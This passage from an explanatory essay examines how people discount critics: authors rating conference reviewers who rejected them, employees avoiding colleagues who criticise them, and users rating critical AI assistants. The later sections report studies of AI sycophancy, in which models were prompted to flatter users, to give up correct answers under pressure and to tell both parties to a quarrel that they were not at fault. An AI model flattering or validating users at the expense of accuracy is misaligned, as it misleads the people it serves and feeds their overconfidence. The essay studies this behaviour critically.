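The question about understanding comes closest to a judgement of the reviewer's competence. Authors thought that reviewers who wanted to reject their paper had understood it less well, by more than a full point on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so they were derogating these reviewers as well as expressing dissatisfaction. Hoorens and colleagues expected precise questions to leave less room for bias than vague ones, but here the gap on understanding was 28 per cent of its scale, compared with 23 per cent for the vaguer question about overall quality.

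Revenge can explain little of this. An author could have enjoyed giving a low rating, but it had no consequences for the reviewer and no effect on whether the conference accepted the paper.

### What the matching rules out

The comparison is only between ratings that the same author gave to different reviews of the same paper, so the gap can't arise because authors with weak papers are grumpier or because some authors rate everyone harshly.

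The analysis had to control for length because people overrate long reviews. Goldberg and colleagues showed this in a separate randomised experiment. They padded ten reviews with repetition, for example by copying the paper's abstract into the summary, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They then gave either the original or the padded versions to 458 people who had not seen the reviews before. Ratings averaged 4.29 for the padded reviews and 3.73 for the originals. Nearly tripling the length raised ratings by only about half a point, so a length difference of up to one and a half times can't account for a gap of 1.41 unless authors are far more impressed by length than the people in the experiment.

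The control for quality is weaker. Two reviews could meet the condition while differing by a whole point, and the ratings were noisy. When two people compared the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better in roughly 30 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. But this noise would favour reviews that recommended acceptance only if those reviews were generally better, and people with no stake in the paper saw no strong trend in that direction. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) offers some further support from ICLR, another machine learning conference. When a language model scored the quality of reviews of accepted and rejected papers, the averages for the two groups differed by at most 0.37 points on any question. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns whether the paper was accepted, not what each reviewer recommended.

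### Misreadings that only the author can see

The more serious objection is that the authors may have been right and the detached observers wrong. An author will notice at once that a reviewer has confused two of the paper's theorems, while an outsider who reads the paper for an hour may not.

Even authors with no wish to protect themselves may also find more errors in rejecting reviews than in accepting ones, when both contain just as many. Suppose one reviewer rejects a paper because he wrongly thinks a proof has a hole in it, and another accepts a paper because he overlooks a real hole. The author can see the first mistake because she knows why the proof works. She can't see the second, since she would have fixed the hole if she had known about it.

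An author also has reason to doubt a critic before reading the details of the review. Suppose the writer in the earlier example, who was 80 per cent sure of her draft, receives one favourable and one unfavourable verdict on it. By Bayes' rule, she should then be 55 per cent sure that the favourable judge is competent and 26 per cent sure that the other one is. Authors who submit to a selective conference presumably think well of their papers, so they could rate favourable reviewers much higher than unfavourable ones even if their pride were not hurt.

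Reviewing at NeurIPS is also unreliable enough to justify some doubt. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent groups of reviewers, and for 16 to 23 per cent of papers the decision could have gone either way depending on the group (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025, *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*). But authors are not reliable judges of their own papers either. Goldberg and colleagues cite another experiment from 2021, in which co-authors of several papers disagreed about the papers' relative contribution 32 per cent of the time. Authors disagreed with the review process only slightly more often, 34 per cent of the time.

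Misreadings probably explain only part of the gap. For misreadings to explain all of it, the typical rejecting review would need a flaw worth about 1.4 points that the author saw and everyone else missed, including people who had reviewed the same paper. On the conference's scale, one point separates an acceptable review from one with a serious flaw. Misreadings also don't easily explain the coverage ratings. The form defined coverage as commenting on the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution, strengths and weaknesses, which an outsider can check almost as well as an author. Authors still rated the rejecting reviews nearly a point lower on it. General dissatisfaction seems to have spread to questions that had little to do with the verdict, as it did with the students who marked down the classroom projector.

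Goldberg and colleagues could not assign verdicts at random, so favourable and unfavourable reviews may also differ in other ways. A rejecting review may be ruder, for example, and politeness was part of the definition of constructive feedback. The pairs also come only from papers that received both kinds of verdict, so these authors had a favourable review in front of them while they judged the unfavourable one. That gave them an argument against the critic and a sharp contrast. Authors whose reviewers all recommended rejection might react differently. The volunteers knew they were taking part in an experiment, and they may not resemble the authors who declined.

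A conference could test the explanation about misreadings by showing external reviewers the author's reply to each review and asking them to rate the reviews again. If their ratings of the rejecting reviews fell close to the author's, the author had probably seen real mistakes. If their ratings hardly changed, the gap would mostly be outcome-induced bias, though the test would not show whether that bias came from pride or from an honest but inflated opinion of the paper.

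### Correcting the ratings for the verdict

A conference that wants to reward good reviewers may not care why authors mark down the ones who reject them, so long as it can remove the effect. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, proposed a way to do so. It uses the fact that the organisers know what verdict each author received. In their model, each rating is a sum:

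rating = true quality + bias + noise

The true quality is that of the reviewer (or the course, in their main example) and is the same in every rating of that reviewer. The bias depends on the verdict the author received. The noise is whatever else made this author's rating higher or lower, and it averages zero.

The method does not assume that a rejection costs a reviewer any particular number of points. It assumes only an order, in which the bias of an author who received an acceptance is at least as favourable as the bias of an author who received a rejection. Subject to that order, the computer chooses the qualities and the biases that make this total as small as possible:

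sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + λ × sum of (bias)²

The first part measures how badly the chosen values fit the ratings. The second penalizes large estimated biases, with weight λ (lambda). If λ is zero, the method explains as much as it can by bias. As λ grows without limit, the estimated biases shrink to zero and the answer becomes the plain average of each reviewer's ratings.

An invented example shows how an order alone can be informative. A strict reviewer and a lenient one have each reviewed four papers.

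| Reviewer | Ratings from authors after a rejection | Ratings from authors after an acceptance | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Lenient | 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 |

Both reviewers have the same four ratings, so their averages are equal. But one author gave the strict reviewer a 5 despite a rejection, while another gave the lenient reviewer only a 4 despite an acceptance. If the accepted author was at least as favourably biased as the rejected one, the strict reviewer must be at least one point better, leaving noise aside. By the same reasoning, she is at most three points better, because she received a 6 after an acceptance and the lenient reviewer received a 3 after a rejection.

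With λ at zero, any gap between one and three points fits the ratings perfectly. Wang and colleagues break such ties by choosing the smallest biases. Here that gives a gap of one point, with the strict reviewer at 5 and the lenient one at 4. The authors' biases then run from −2 to +2 and add up to zero. With λ at 0.25, the method attributes less to bias and gives the strict reviewer 4.75 and the lenient one 4.25. With an infinite λ, both reviewers return to 4.5.

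The choice of λ therefore matters, but the organisers don't know in advance how much of the variation is bias. Wang and colleagues use the ratings to choose it. For each candidate λ, they estimate the qualities and biases from half of the ratings, then estimate the bias in each remaining rating from its nearest neighbours in the order. They keep the λ that best predicts the ratings they held back.

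They proved that, given enough ratings and certain conditions on the order, this procedure finds the true qualities when there is bias and no noise. When there is noise and no bias, it gives the plain average, which is then about the best anyone can do. They had no proof for the usual case, which has both. In simulations, the method beat the plain average when there was bias and some courses had many more satisfied students than others. It did worse than the average when there was only noise, because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist. One test used real grades from ten sections of a statistics course at Indiana University, but the student ratings were computer-generated.

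Several of the method's assumptions fit reviewers less well than teachers. A class in the Indiana data had about 50 students. NeurIPS received 33,371 reviews from 10,406 reviewers in 2022, about three each, so even if every author gave a rating, a few unusual ratings could decide a reviewer's score. The order must also hold for every pair of authors, so the method has to treat a generous author whose paper was rejected, or a sour one whose paper was accepted, as noise. Authors do seem to vary a lot in leniency. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that its variance was about 1.7 times as large among authors as among the other raters. Some of the variance among authors may come from the verdicts on their papers, which the estimate did not take into account.

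The method also assumes that a reviewer's true quality is the same whether she accepts or rejects a paper. If reviewers misread the papers they reject more often, the method will treat authors' justified complaints as bias and raise the scores of careless reviewers. Wang and colleagues advise users to check the order separately before relying on it, and to compare the corrected scores with ordinary averages. They also warn that the method doesn't address bias related to a teacher's demographic characteristics, so the extra penalty that students in some studies gave to women after a bad grade could remain after the correction. The same model could apply to any ratings that depend on a verdict, including users' ratings of AI assistants, provided that someone has recorded the verdict.

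### Rating a review before seeing the verdict

Another approach is to collect the ratings before the verdict can affect them, as Hoorens and colleagues recommended for students. Kim and colleagues proposed a version of this for AI conferences, citing the bias at NeurIPS. The conference would first release only the reviewer's summary of the paper, list of its strengths and any clarifying questions. Authors would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. They would then see the weaknesses and the score, but could no longer change their ratings.

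The senior researcher deciding on the paper would see the ratings, together with the reviewer's average across other papers. The best reviewers would earn public badges, and persistently poor ones could lose the right to review or submit papers. Averaging over several papers would dilute the effect of one resentful author. Goldberg and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when their ratings count. Ratings collected after the verdict would then give authors an opportunity for revenge, which those in the study did not.

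Kim and colleagues note that reviewers might write long, warm lists of strengths to please authors, and they suggest a length limit. Reviewers of papers with few strengths to list could be exempt from being rated. Some people might also refuse to review if authors are going to rate them, and conferences already struggle to find reviewers. Kim and colleagues expect the badges to make up for this, which is speculative. They recommend starting with a pilot in a workshop or a small section of a conference.

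The proposal would probably reduce the bias, but authors can often guess a verdict from faint praise, such as when the only strength a reviewer lists is that "the paper is clearly formatted". The ratings would also leave out the criticisms, which are the part of a review that most needs checking. In the matched pairs at NeurIPS, the largest gap on any single criterion was on whether the reviewer had supported her judgements, which authors can't assess before reading those judgements. A conference could ask authors about the criticisms later and correct only those answers for the effect of the verdict.

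### Reviews written by AI

Authors can now discredit a reviewer by claiming that a chatbot wrote the review, and they are sometimes right. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors said were AI-generated. AI-detection software classified 86 per cent of them as fully AI-generated and only 3 per cent as fully human. Detectors make mistakes, and authors may have reported only the most obvious cases. Still, these authors had evidence for their suspicions, however they felt about the verdict. Finding out whether disappointment also plays a part would require checking how often authors report AI-written reviews that praise their papers.

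There is also some reason to trust AI reviews less. In the same paper, average scores from human reviews predicted the conference's final decisions better than those from AI reviews. This may be partly because the people who made those decisions gave more weight to human reviewers.

Comparisons of authors' ratings of human and AI reviews have to account for the verdict, because AI reviewers tend to be more generous. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) compared human reviews from NeurIPS 2022 with reviews of the same papers by three language models, all of which gave higher scores than the human reviewers. An author who prefers the AI review may simply prefer the higher score. Goldberg and colleagues made this point about a 2023 study in which authors found GPT-4's reviews more helpful than some human ones, and added that authors might also rate AI reviews more highly because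 of their length.

The largest trial so far avoided part of this problem. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI gave all 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed authors and reviewers, who rated the reviews on a five-point scale. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine questions, with the largest advantages in spotting technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points they had not considered (0.61). They also thought that the AI reviews put too much emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical errors than the human ones.

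Authors consistently favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. Outcome-induced bias would produce this pattern, because the human reviewers had recommended rejecting many of the papers and the AI had made no recommendation on acceptance. Authors may also have more use for detailed suggestions, and the AI reviews contained many of them.

Biswas and colleagues report authors' answers separately for accepted and rejected papers on one question, how thorough the review was. Both groups rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, so resentment over rejection can't be the whole explanation. But thoroughness is the quality most likely to benefit from length. In Goldberg's experiment, padding raised ratings of coverage more than any other rating, and respondents at AAAI complained that the AI reviews were too long. Authors' ratings also varied more for the human reviews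 than for the AI ones. This would be expected if authors liked the reviewers who accepted their papers and disliked the others, but human reviewers probably vary more in quality as well.

The survey was also voluntary, so people who chose to comment on an AI review may have been unusually enthusiastic about the idea or unusually hostile to it. The survey collected 575 responses from authors about AI reviews and 2,500 about human ones. Biswas and colleagues compared the averages of the two sets, whereas Goldberg and colleagues had matched reviews of the same paper.

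AI reviews allow an experiment that would be hard to run with human reviewers. A conference could have an AI system write a review and a recommendation for every paper, then show the recommendation to a random half of the authors before they rate the review. The review text would be the same either way, including any misreadings. Among papers the AI recommended rejecting, if authors who saw the recommendation rated their reviews lower than authors who did not, seeing it would have caused the difference.

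## Employees who avoid or dislike colleagues who criticise them

An employee may work beside her critic for years, unlike an author, who rarely deals with an anonymous reviewer again. If she thinks less of him, she can keep asking for his advice or stop talking to him, and her choice affects the feedback she gets later.

### Disliking whoever brings bad news

People can come to dislike someone who hasn't criticised them. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments in which people disliked those who brought them bad news, even when the messengers were innocent. In a preregistered laboratory experiment, participants heard the result of a random drawing from another person, and those who heard bad news rated that person as less likeable. In one experiment, described in Big Think's *“Shooting the messenger” is a real condition, explain scientists*, a research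 assistant picked a number to decide whether the participant won an extra $2.

Losing a draw doesn't reflect a person's ability, so the loss didn't threaten these participants' self-image. The messenger hadn't made a judgement for them to doubt, either. That leaves dislike of him as the explanation for their ratings.

John and colleagues suggest that people want chance events to make sense, so they look for someone to hold responsible and settle on whoever is nearest. Participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. Those who disliked him more were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that he had bad motives. Either the belief or the dislike could have come first, since people readily believe the worst of someone they dislike. The researchers therefore ran two further experiments in which they varied what participants knew about the messenger's motives. Participants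 disliked him less when they learned that he meant well. According to *The Bearer of Bad News*, jdt's blog summary of the experiments, an apology or sympathy didn't have this effect, and people did not dislike bystanders who were merely present.

Unlike these messengers, a critic has made a judgement, and his motives may really be bad. A colleague competing for the same promotion has a reason to run down someone's work, and an employee who suspects him may be right. But the experiments suggest that employees will also suspect critics who have no such reason, and perhaps a manager who only passes on a committee's decision. The experiments don't show that employees will think these people incompetent.

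### Dropping colleagues who criticise

In the conference poster *Shopping for Confirmation*, Green, Gino and Staats (2016) studied whether employees act on such feelings. They used records from about 250 employees of a food-processing company in the western United States. Each December from 2012 to 2014, the employees evaluated themselves and one another, and each January they named the colleagues in their network. Green et al. called feedback disconfirming if a colleague rated an employee lower than she had rated herself.

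Employees who got disconfirming feedback from a colleague were more likely to drop that colleague from their network the next year, though the poster gives no figure for how much more likely. When the feedback came from someone they had to work with and couldn't drop, employees instead formed new relationships with people who had few connections to their usual group. The researchers called this shopping for confirmation, and found that employees who did it performed worse over the following year.

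The order of events fits their explanation, because employees named their networks a few weeks after the reviews. But nobody assigned the reviews at random. Two colleagues who already get on badly may rate each other low in December and stop working together in January, with the quarrel causing both. An employee whose work is getting worse may receive poor reviews, look for new contacts and perform badly the next year without any of these causing the others. The definition of disconfirming feedback is also a problem, because someone who gives herself top marks will receive more of it than a modest colleague whose work is just as good, and she may also be harder to work with.

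In a laboratory experiment, the researchers asked 305 students to write a short story and rate its creativity from 1 to 10. They then gave each student a review, supposedly from a partner, with an assigned score two points above or below the student's own rating. The partner was a computer script, according to *Negative feedback can do more harm than good*, an article about the research on the human-resources website People Matters. Students who got a score below their own rating found the feedback more threatening and were less inclined to work with the partner again.

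The two scores were equally far from the scores the students gave their own stories, so surprise alone should have lowered the partner's credibility equally in both groups. The design resembles Thaler's, where good and bad news were equally likely, but it is less exact. A student who privately thinks her story is an 8 may modestly write down 7, and a 5 is then further from her real opinion than a 9 is. The difference between the groups might also have come from the praise, if students were keener to work with someone who had flattered them. The researchers checked this in another experiment, in which the favourable score only matched the student's own, and the results were similar.

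Of the students who received the lower score, 56.2 per cent sought advice from their partner, compared with 70.1 per cent of the others. The poster presents these figures with the experiment on stories, but People Matters attributes them to a later one in which students solving a brain-teaser could ask for advice from someone who had been told how to do it. In that experiment, the students who had received the lower score also did much worse on the brain-teaser. This is clearer evidence than the company data that avoiding a critic can harm performance, although the researchers had made sure that the advice was useful.

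The difference in advice-seeking seems to have depended on how threatened the students felt. Once Green and colleagues accounted for this, the score had almost no remaining effect (a coefficient of −0.045, with a standard error of 0.21). But they randomly assigned only the scores, not the feeling of threat, and a student who thought the review was unfair might have called it threatening for that reason. The poster also has no measure of whether students thought the partner was a poor judge. A student can respect a critic's judgement but still avoid him because his company is unpleasant, or because she assumes he doesn't want to work with her.

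In a further experiment, some students wrote for ten minutes about the values that mattered most to them before they got the low score. They did not find the feedback threatening and kept the relationship. In the experiment by Hoorens and colleagues, similar exercises did not raise students' ratings of the professor who failed them, so writing about their values may make it easier for people to face a critic without improving their opinion of the critic.

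Avoiding critics also changes the evidence a person has about her own work. If four of an employee's ten colleagues think her work is poor and she stops dealing with two of those four, the share of critics among her remaining colleagues falls from 40 per cent to 25, although her work hasn't changed. She may weigh each remaining opinion fairly and still end up overconfident, like someone who repeats a medical test only when the result is bad. Replacing an AI assistant that challenges her with an agreeable one is even easier than avoiding a colleague.

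### How much weight the study can bear

The business press has cited *Shopping for Confirmation* widely, but the paper was slow to reach a journal. Green (2020) still listed it as a working paper in his *Curriculum Vitae* four years after the poster, with "confirmation" in the title changed to "affirmation".

One of its three authors, Francesca Gino, also lost her tenure and her post at Harvard University in 2025, after an internal investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, according to The Daily Beast's *Harvard Fires Star Business Professor for Faking Her Findings on Honesty*, which cites GBH News. Gino denies this, and wrote in 2023 that she had not falsified or manipulated data. She sued Harvard, but a judge ruled against her on 2 November 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit*. The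 judge found that no reasonable jury could conclude that Harvard had acted dishonestly, without a reasonable basis or against its own procedures, but did not decide whether Gino had manipulated the data.

Harvard's findings concerned other papers, so they are not evidence that anything is wrong with this one, but they are a reason to want an independent team to repeat the study, particularly since it hadn't passed a journal's review by 2020. Until then, the study is best treated as support for the plausible idea that some people avoid colleagues who criticise them. The evidence that this makes employees worse at their jobs is weaker, and neither result is a sound basis for predicting how many employees will drop a critic.

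### When employees accept criticism

In 2004, Lisa Steelman and Kelly Rutkowski reported that employees were more motivated to improve by unfavourable feedback when they thought its source credible, when the feedback was of high quality and when the source delivered it considerately. Credibility is itself a judgement of the source, so an employee who has decided to discredit her manager will report both that he isn't credible and that she isn't motivated. High-quality feedback gives her a reason to trust him, because identifying a specific mistake shows that he has read her work. She may learn something about his motives from considerate delivery, but it doesn't make his criticism more accurate.

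In *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988), Robert Baron gave 83 undergraduates either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. The constructive criticism was specific and considerate, while the destructive criticism was vague and inconsiderate and blamed poor performance on the student's own failings. Students who received destructive criticism reported more anger and tension, and said they would be more likely to resist the critic in future disagreements.

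The experiment measured feelings and intentions, so it is good evidence that careful criticism hurts less, but not that people think a careful critic is a better judge. It also cannot show which part of the treatment mattered. A student might reasonably distrust a critic who calls her lazy without having seen her work, but she has much less reason to distrust one who is only curt.

Critics may gain more credibility by talking about the future. Gnepp and Klayman, whose research Forbes describes, studied feedback discussions that focused on what an employee could do next rather than on past failures. Klayman says the two sides might still disagree about what caused the poor performance, but recipients found even heavily negative feedback credible and useful. He argues that nobody can undo a past failure, so a person who wants to keep her self-esteem has to dispute it, but she can improve in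 future without disputing anything. If he is right, these discussions remove part of the motive for discrediting the critic. They also avoid the question of why the work went wrong, on which the employee is most likely to have evidence against the critic.

People's reactions to criticism also depend on who the critic is. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don’t tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked people to recall criticism from someone at work other than their boss. The critic came either from the participant's own group, usually their team or people in the same position, or from another group, usually a different team or department. Participants rated the critic's motives, trustworthiness and credibility, and how constructive and how threatening the criticism was. The researchers combined these ratings into one score from 1 to 7, where a higher score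 means a more negative reaction.

In the first study, 196 people each recalled one insider and one outsider who had criticised them. Outsiders scored 4.82 and insiders 3.90. In the second, 385 people recalled either insiders or outsiders, and the gap was smaller, at 4.79 against 4.30. People in the first study also felt worse after criticism from outsiders and accepted it less often. Their opinions of the critic and their motivation to improve helped to explain the lower acceptance, but their feelings did not. In the second study, the critic's group made no reliable difference to how people felt, but they still thought less of outsiders. Being an outsider therefore seems to affect mainly how people judge the critic, although the combined score includes the feeling of threat.

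This isn't necessarily prejudice against other departments. A colleague from another team has usually seen less of a person's work and may not know why she did it that way, so his criticism deserves less weight on average. Participants also chose which incidents to recall, and a person may remember an outsider's criticism because it was unfair. Rösler and colleagues ruled out some other differences, finding that participants considered criticism from outsiders no more severe and, in the first study, liked both kinds of critic about equally.

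The two studies also compared criticism of a person's competence, such as saying that she made mistakes, with criticism of her morality, such as saying that she lied about having done a task. In both, people were more motivated to improve after criticism of their competence. In the second, they also thought better of the critic (4.34 against 4.73) and reported changing their behaviour more. The difference was similar for insiders and outsiders. A colleague from another department can't easily join the team, but he can keep his criticism to competence, by saying that the figures are wrong without implying that someone hid the right ones.

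A critic's reputation for being harsh or lenient should affect how much his verdict matters, even if everyone agrees he is honest. Suppose a harsh manager criticises 80 per cent of good work and 90 per cent of poor work, while a lenient one criticises 5 per cent of good work and 30 per cent of poor work. An employee who is 80 per cent sure that her work is good should still be about 78 per cent sure after the harsh manager criticises it, but only 40 per cent sure after the lenient one does. Praise from the harsh manager should raise her confidence more, to about 89 per cent, compared with 84 per cent after praise from the lenient one.

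In a master's thesis, *The Effect of Evaluator Reputation on Feedback Acceptance*, Spencer (2014) tested a similar prediction on 113 students. The students wrote stories about photographs as a supposed test of social awareness. A research assistant then lowered her voice and told each student either that the evaluator was really harsh and everyone so far had received a really bad evaluation, or that the evaluator was really easy and everyone so far had received a really good one. The evaluator gave each student a randomly assigned score of 9.7 or 4.3 out of 10, and the students then rated their own social awareness.

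| Score from the evaluator | Self-rating after an easy evaluator | Self-rating after a harsh evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

As expected, a low score lowered the students' self-ratings more when it came from the easy evaluator. But they unexpectedly gave less weight to a high score from the harsh evaluator than to one from the easy evaluator, though praise from the harsh one should have been worth more. Spencer thought that students might see an easy evaluator as generally more likeable and credible, or might suspect a harsh one of insincerity when she gave praise. She also acknowledged that the pattern could be chance. Neither the difference after praise nor the one after criticism was statistically significant on its own, and the interaction between them only just reached the usual threshold.

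Spencer didn't ask the students what they thought of the evaluator's competence, so the experiment is evidence about discounting, not derogation.

Spencer suggests that managers and teachers who want people to take their feedback seriously should appear fairly lenient, though she adds that students may study less for an easy teacher. A manager who starts criticising everyone will soon lose his reputation for leniency, and his employees will then have good reason to give each criticism less weight.

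## Users who rate AI that criticises or contradicts them

In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer that either praised their suggestions or gave plain feedback. Players who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing still thought better of the computer, and of their own performance, than those who got plain feedback. A year later, Youngme Moon and Nass reported that people who had worked on a task with a computer tended to blame it for failure and take credit for success, though less so when its messages suggested a personality like their own.

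Moon and Nass's computer did not criticise anyone, but AI assistants do when people ask them whether an essay is good or who was to blame for a quarrel. The usual complaint is that they criticise too little. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or candour. Users have little reason to take revenge on a chatbot, so if they rate a critical one lower, it is probably because they doubt its answer, feel hurt or dislike the conversation.

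### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. They told the accuracy-first version to point out mistakes and to hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. They told the mildly flattering version to begin with agreement and raise doubts gently, and the strongly flattering version never to contradict the user, even when the user was wrong.

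Before involving any users, Naveed and Fain checked that the versions behaved differently. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. In another, the researchers described the same quarrel to the model from each party's side and counted how often it told both that they were not at fault.

| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure | Quarrels in which it cleared both parties |
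|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 62.7% |

When nobody pressed the model, all four versions scored between 53 and 54 per cent on a test of general knowledge, so the instructions had changed how the model responded to users, not how much it knew.

In the first of two studies with real people, 200 Americans each discussed three policy proposals (stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the versions. After each discussion, they rated the assistant on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than each of the others on respect for their viewpoint, and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower on satisfaction. It also scored 0.5 points lower than the default on trust in its information and reasoning.

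The most flattering version did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these questions. The default may already have been as agreeable as most people wanted. In one test with two possible answers, the default sided with the user 72 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so half the time.

The gap on the trust question, which comes closest to a judgement of the assistant's reliability, was 13 per cent of the scale, compared with 28 per cent when the NeurIPS authors judged how well reviewers had understood their papers. The gap in respect was larger than the gap in trust, which suggests that users objected partly to the assistant's manner. The accuracy-first version had instructions to skip praise and be brief, while both flattering versions had instructions to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether users disliked the disagreement,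 the tone or both.

Some of the loss of trust may also have been reasonable, like the writer's doubts about the judge of her draft. The accuracy-first version was named for its accuracy on other questions with known answers, and nobody measured whether it was more accurate about plastics.

Users still seem to have listened to the accuracy-first version. They became less confident of their opinion after 13.9 per cent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 per cent for the default, although the overall difference among the four versions was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. They also moved about a third of a point further towards disagreeing with the proposal than users of the default did. If they had dismissed the assistant as unreliable, its objections should have had little effect.

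### Feedback on users' own writing

In Naveed and Fain's other study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, which could comment on the draft but not rewrite it. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which version had given the feedback.

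The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average. People who got feedback from the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly flattering version, but the final quality of the emails did not differ significantly between versions. Nearly two-thirds of the participants rated their English as advanced, so there may have been little to improve in a short complaint about headphones.

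The assistant criticised these participants' work, much as the harsh marker criticised the student's. But Naveed and Fain looked only at the participants' drafts and did not ask what they thought of the assistant. The lower ratings for the accuracy-first version come entirely from the policy discussions, where it challenged people's opinions rather than their work.

### Telling users they are in the wrong

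Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied criticism of people's conduct. In two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is to blame. In each case, the readers had blamed the person who posted the story. Participants read a reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong, and then rated it. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model for eight rounds. The model had instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

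In all three experiments, participants preferred the AI that took their side. They rated the quality of its responses 0.5 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.6 to 1.0 points higher.

Cheng and colleagues also measured two kinds of trust. Performance trust covers whether the AI is capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous, while moral trust covers qualities such as truthfulness and integrity. Participants rated the AI that approved of them about 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on both. This is better evidence of derogation than a lower satisfaction score, because participants thought the critical AI less capable, not just less pleasant. General dissatisfaction could still have affected all their answers, as it seems to have done among students rating their teachers.

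The comparison doesn't show whether the criticism lowered the ratings or the approval raised them, because it included no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took a neutral reply as approval.

In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers wrote each reply in two styles, one like a close friend's and the other machine-like and neutral. The style made no significant difference to ratings of quality or competence, or to whether people would return. It affected only moral trust, which approval raised less when the reply was friendly. A critical assistant may therefore keep more of its reputation for integrity by being kind, but users will probably still think it less competent than one that agrees with them.

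The gaps were no larger among people who discussed their own quarrels than among those who imagined one. The gap in quality was 0.46 points for real quarrels, against 0.64 and 0.90 for imagined ones. This counts slightly against self-protection as the main explanation, because people's pride should be hurt more when the quarrel is real. But the experiments differed in other ways. People with real quarrels could argue with the AI for eight rounds, and the researchers had steered them towards minor conflicts.

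Those people may also have had better reason to complain. The critical AI condemned whatever they described, including behaviour that most people would excuse. Someone who had left a rude acquaintance off a guest list and was told this was morally unacceptable would be right to think the AI a poor judge. In the imagined quarrels, the critical reply agreed with the forum's verdict, so participants had less reason to complain, but the gap remained.

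Participants gave the critical AI worse ratings, but many still acted on its criticism. In their letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had heard criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had heard approval.

### Choosing between three styles

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, let people compare styles before choosing one. Each of 500 Americans described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had a short conversation about it with each of three versions of GPT-4o, unlabelled and in random order. One version agreed with them and supported their views, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned their reasoning and offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions about tone.

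When asked which version they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected from random choices. The other 227 people divided fairly evenly between the neutral and challenging versions. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference.

People who chose the agreeable version were especially likely to say they did so because it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely than they were to say that it gave the most objective advice.

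This looks like a difference in liking rather than a belief that the other versions were incompetent. The question was about continuing a conversation, and people might choose differently if they were picking an adviser before an expensive decision. Three exchanges were also too few to learn whose advice would turn out well.

Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues fills part of the gap left by Cheng's. They randomly assigned 391 people to either the agreeable or the neutral version. The agreeable one scored higher for emotional support, for making people feel valued and for making them feel certain about what to do next, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. Agreement therefore earned higher ratings on some measures even though the neutral version criticised nobody. Some of the difference in ratings in other experiments may come from people enjoying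 approval rather than from their discrediting the critic.

The preference for agreeable AI also lasted beyond the first conversation. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those in the groups that used AI had twelve conversations with the agreeable, neutral or challenging version, often about questionable plans such as ending a friendship. Throughout the three weeks, users of the agreeable version found the conversations more helpful, and felt better after them, than users of the other two. They also felt better understood, increasingly so over time, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

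### Calling the AI biased

Someone who thinks an AI is biased can dismiss its criticism without doubting its intelligence. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how political disagreement affects judgements of bias in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, released in September 2025. According to Tech Policy Press's *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first said how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were. They then talked to a chatbot that had no special instructions, one told to validate their beliefs, or one told to challenge them. The experiments also covered other divisive topics, such as abortion. The research had not yet been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

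People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both kinds had instructions to take a side.

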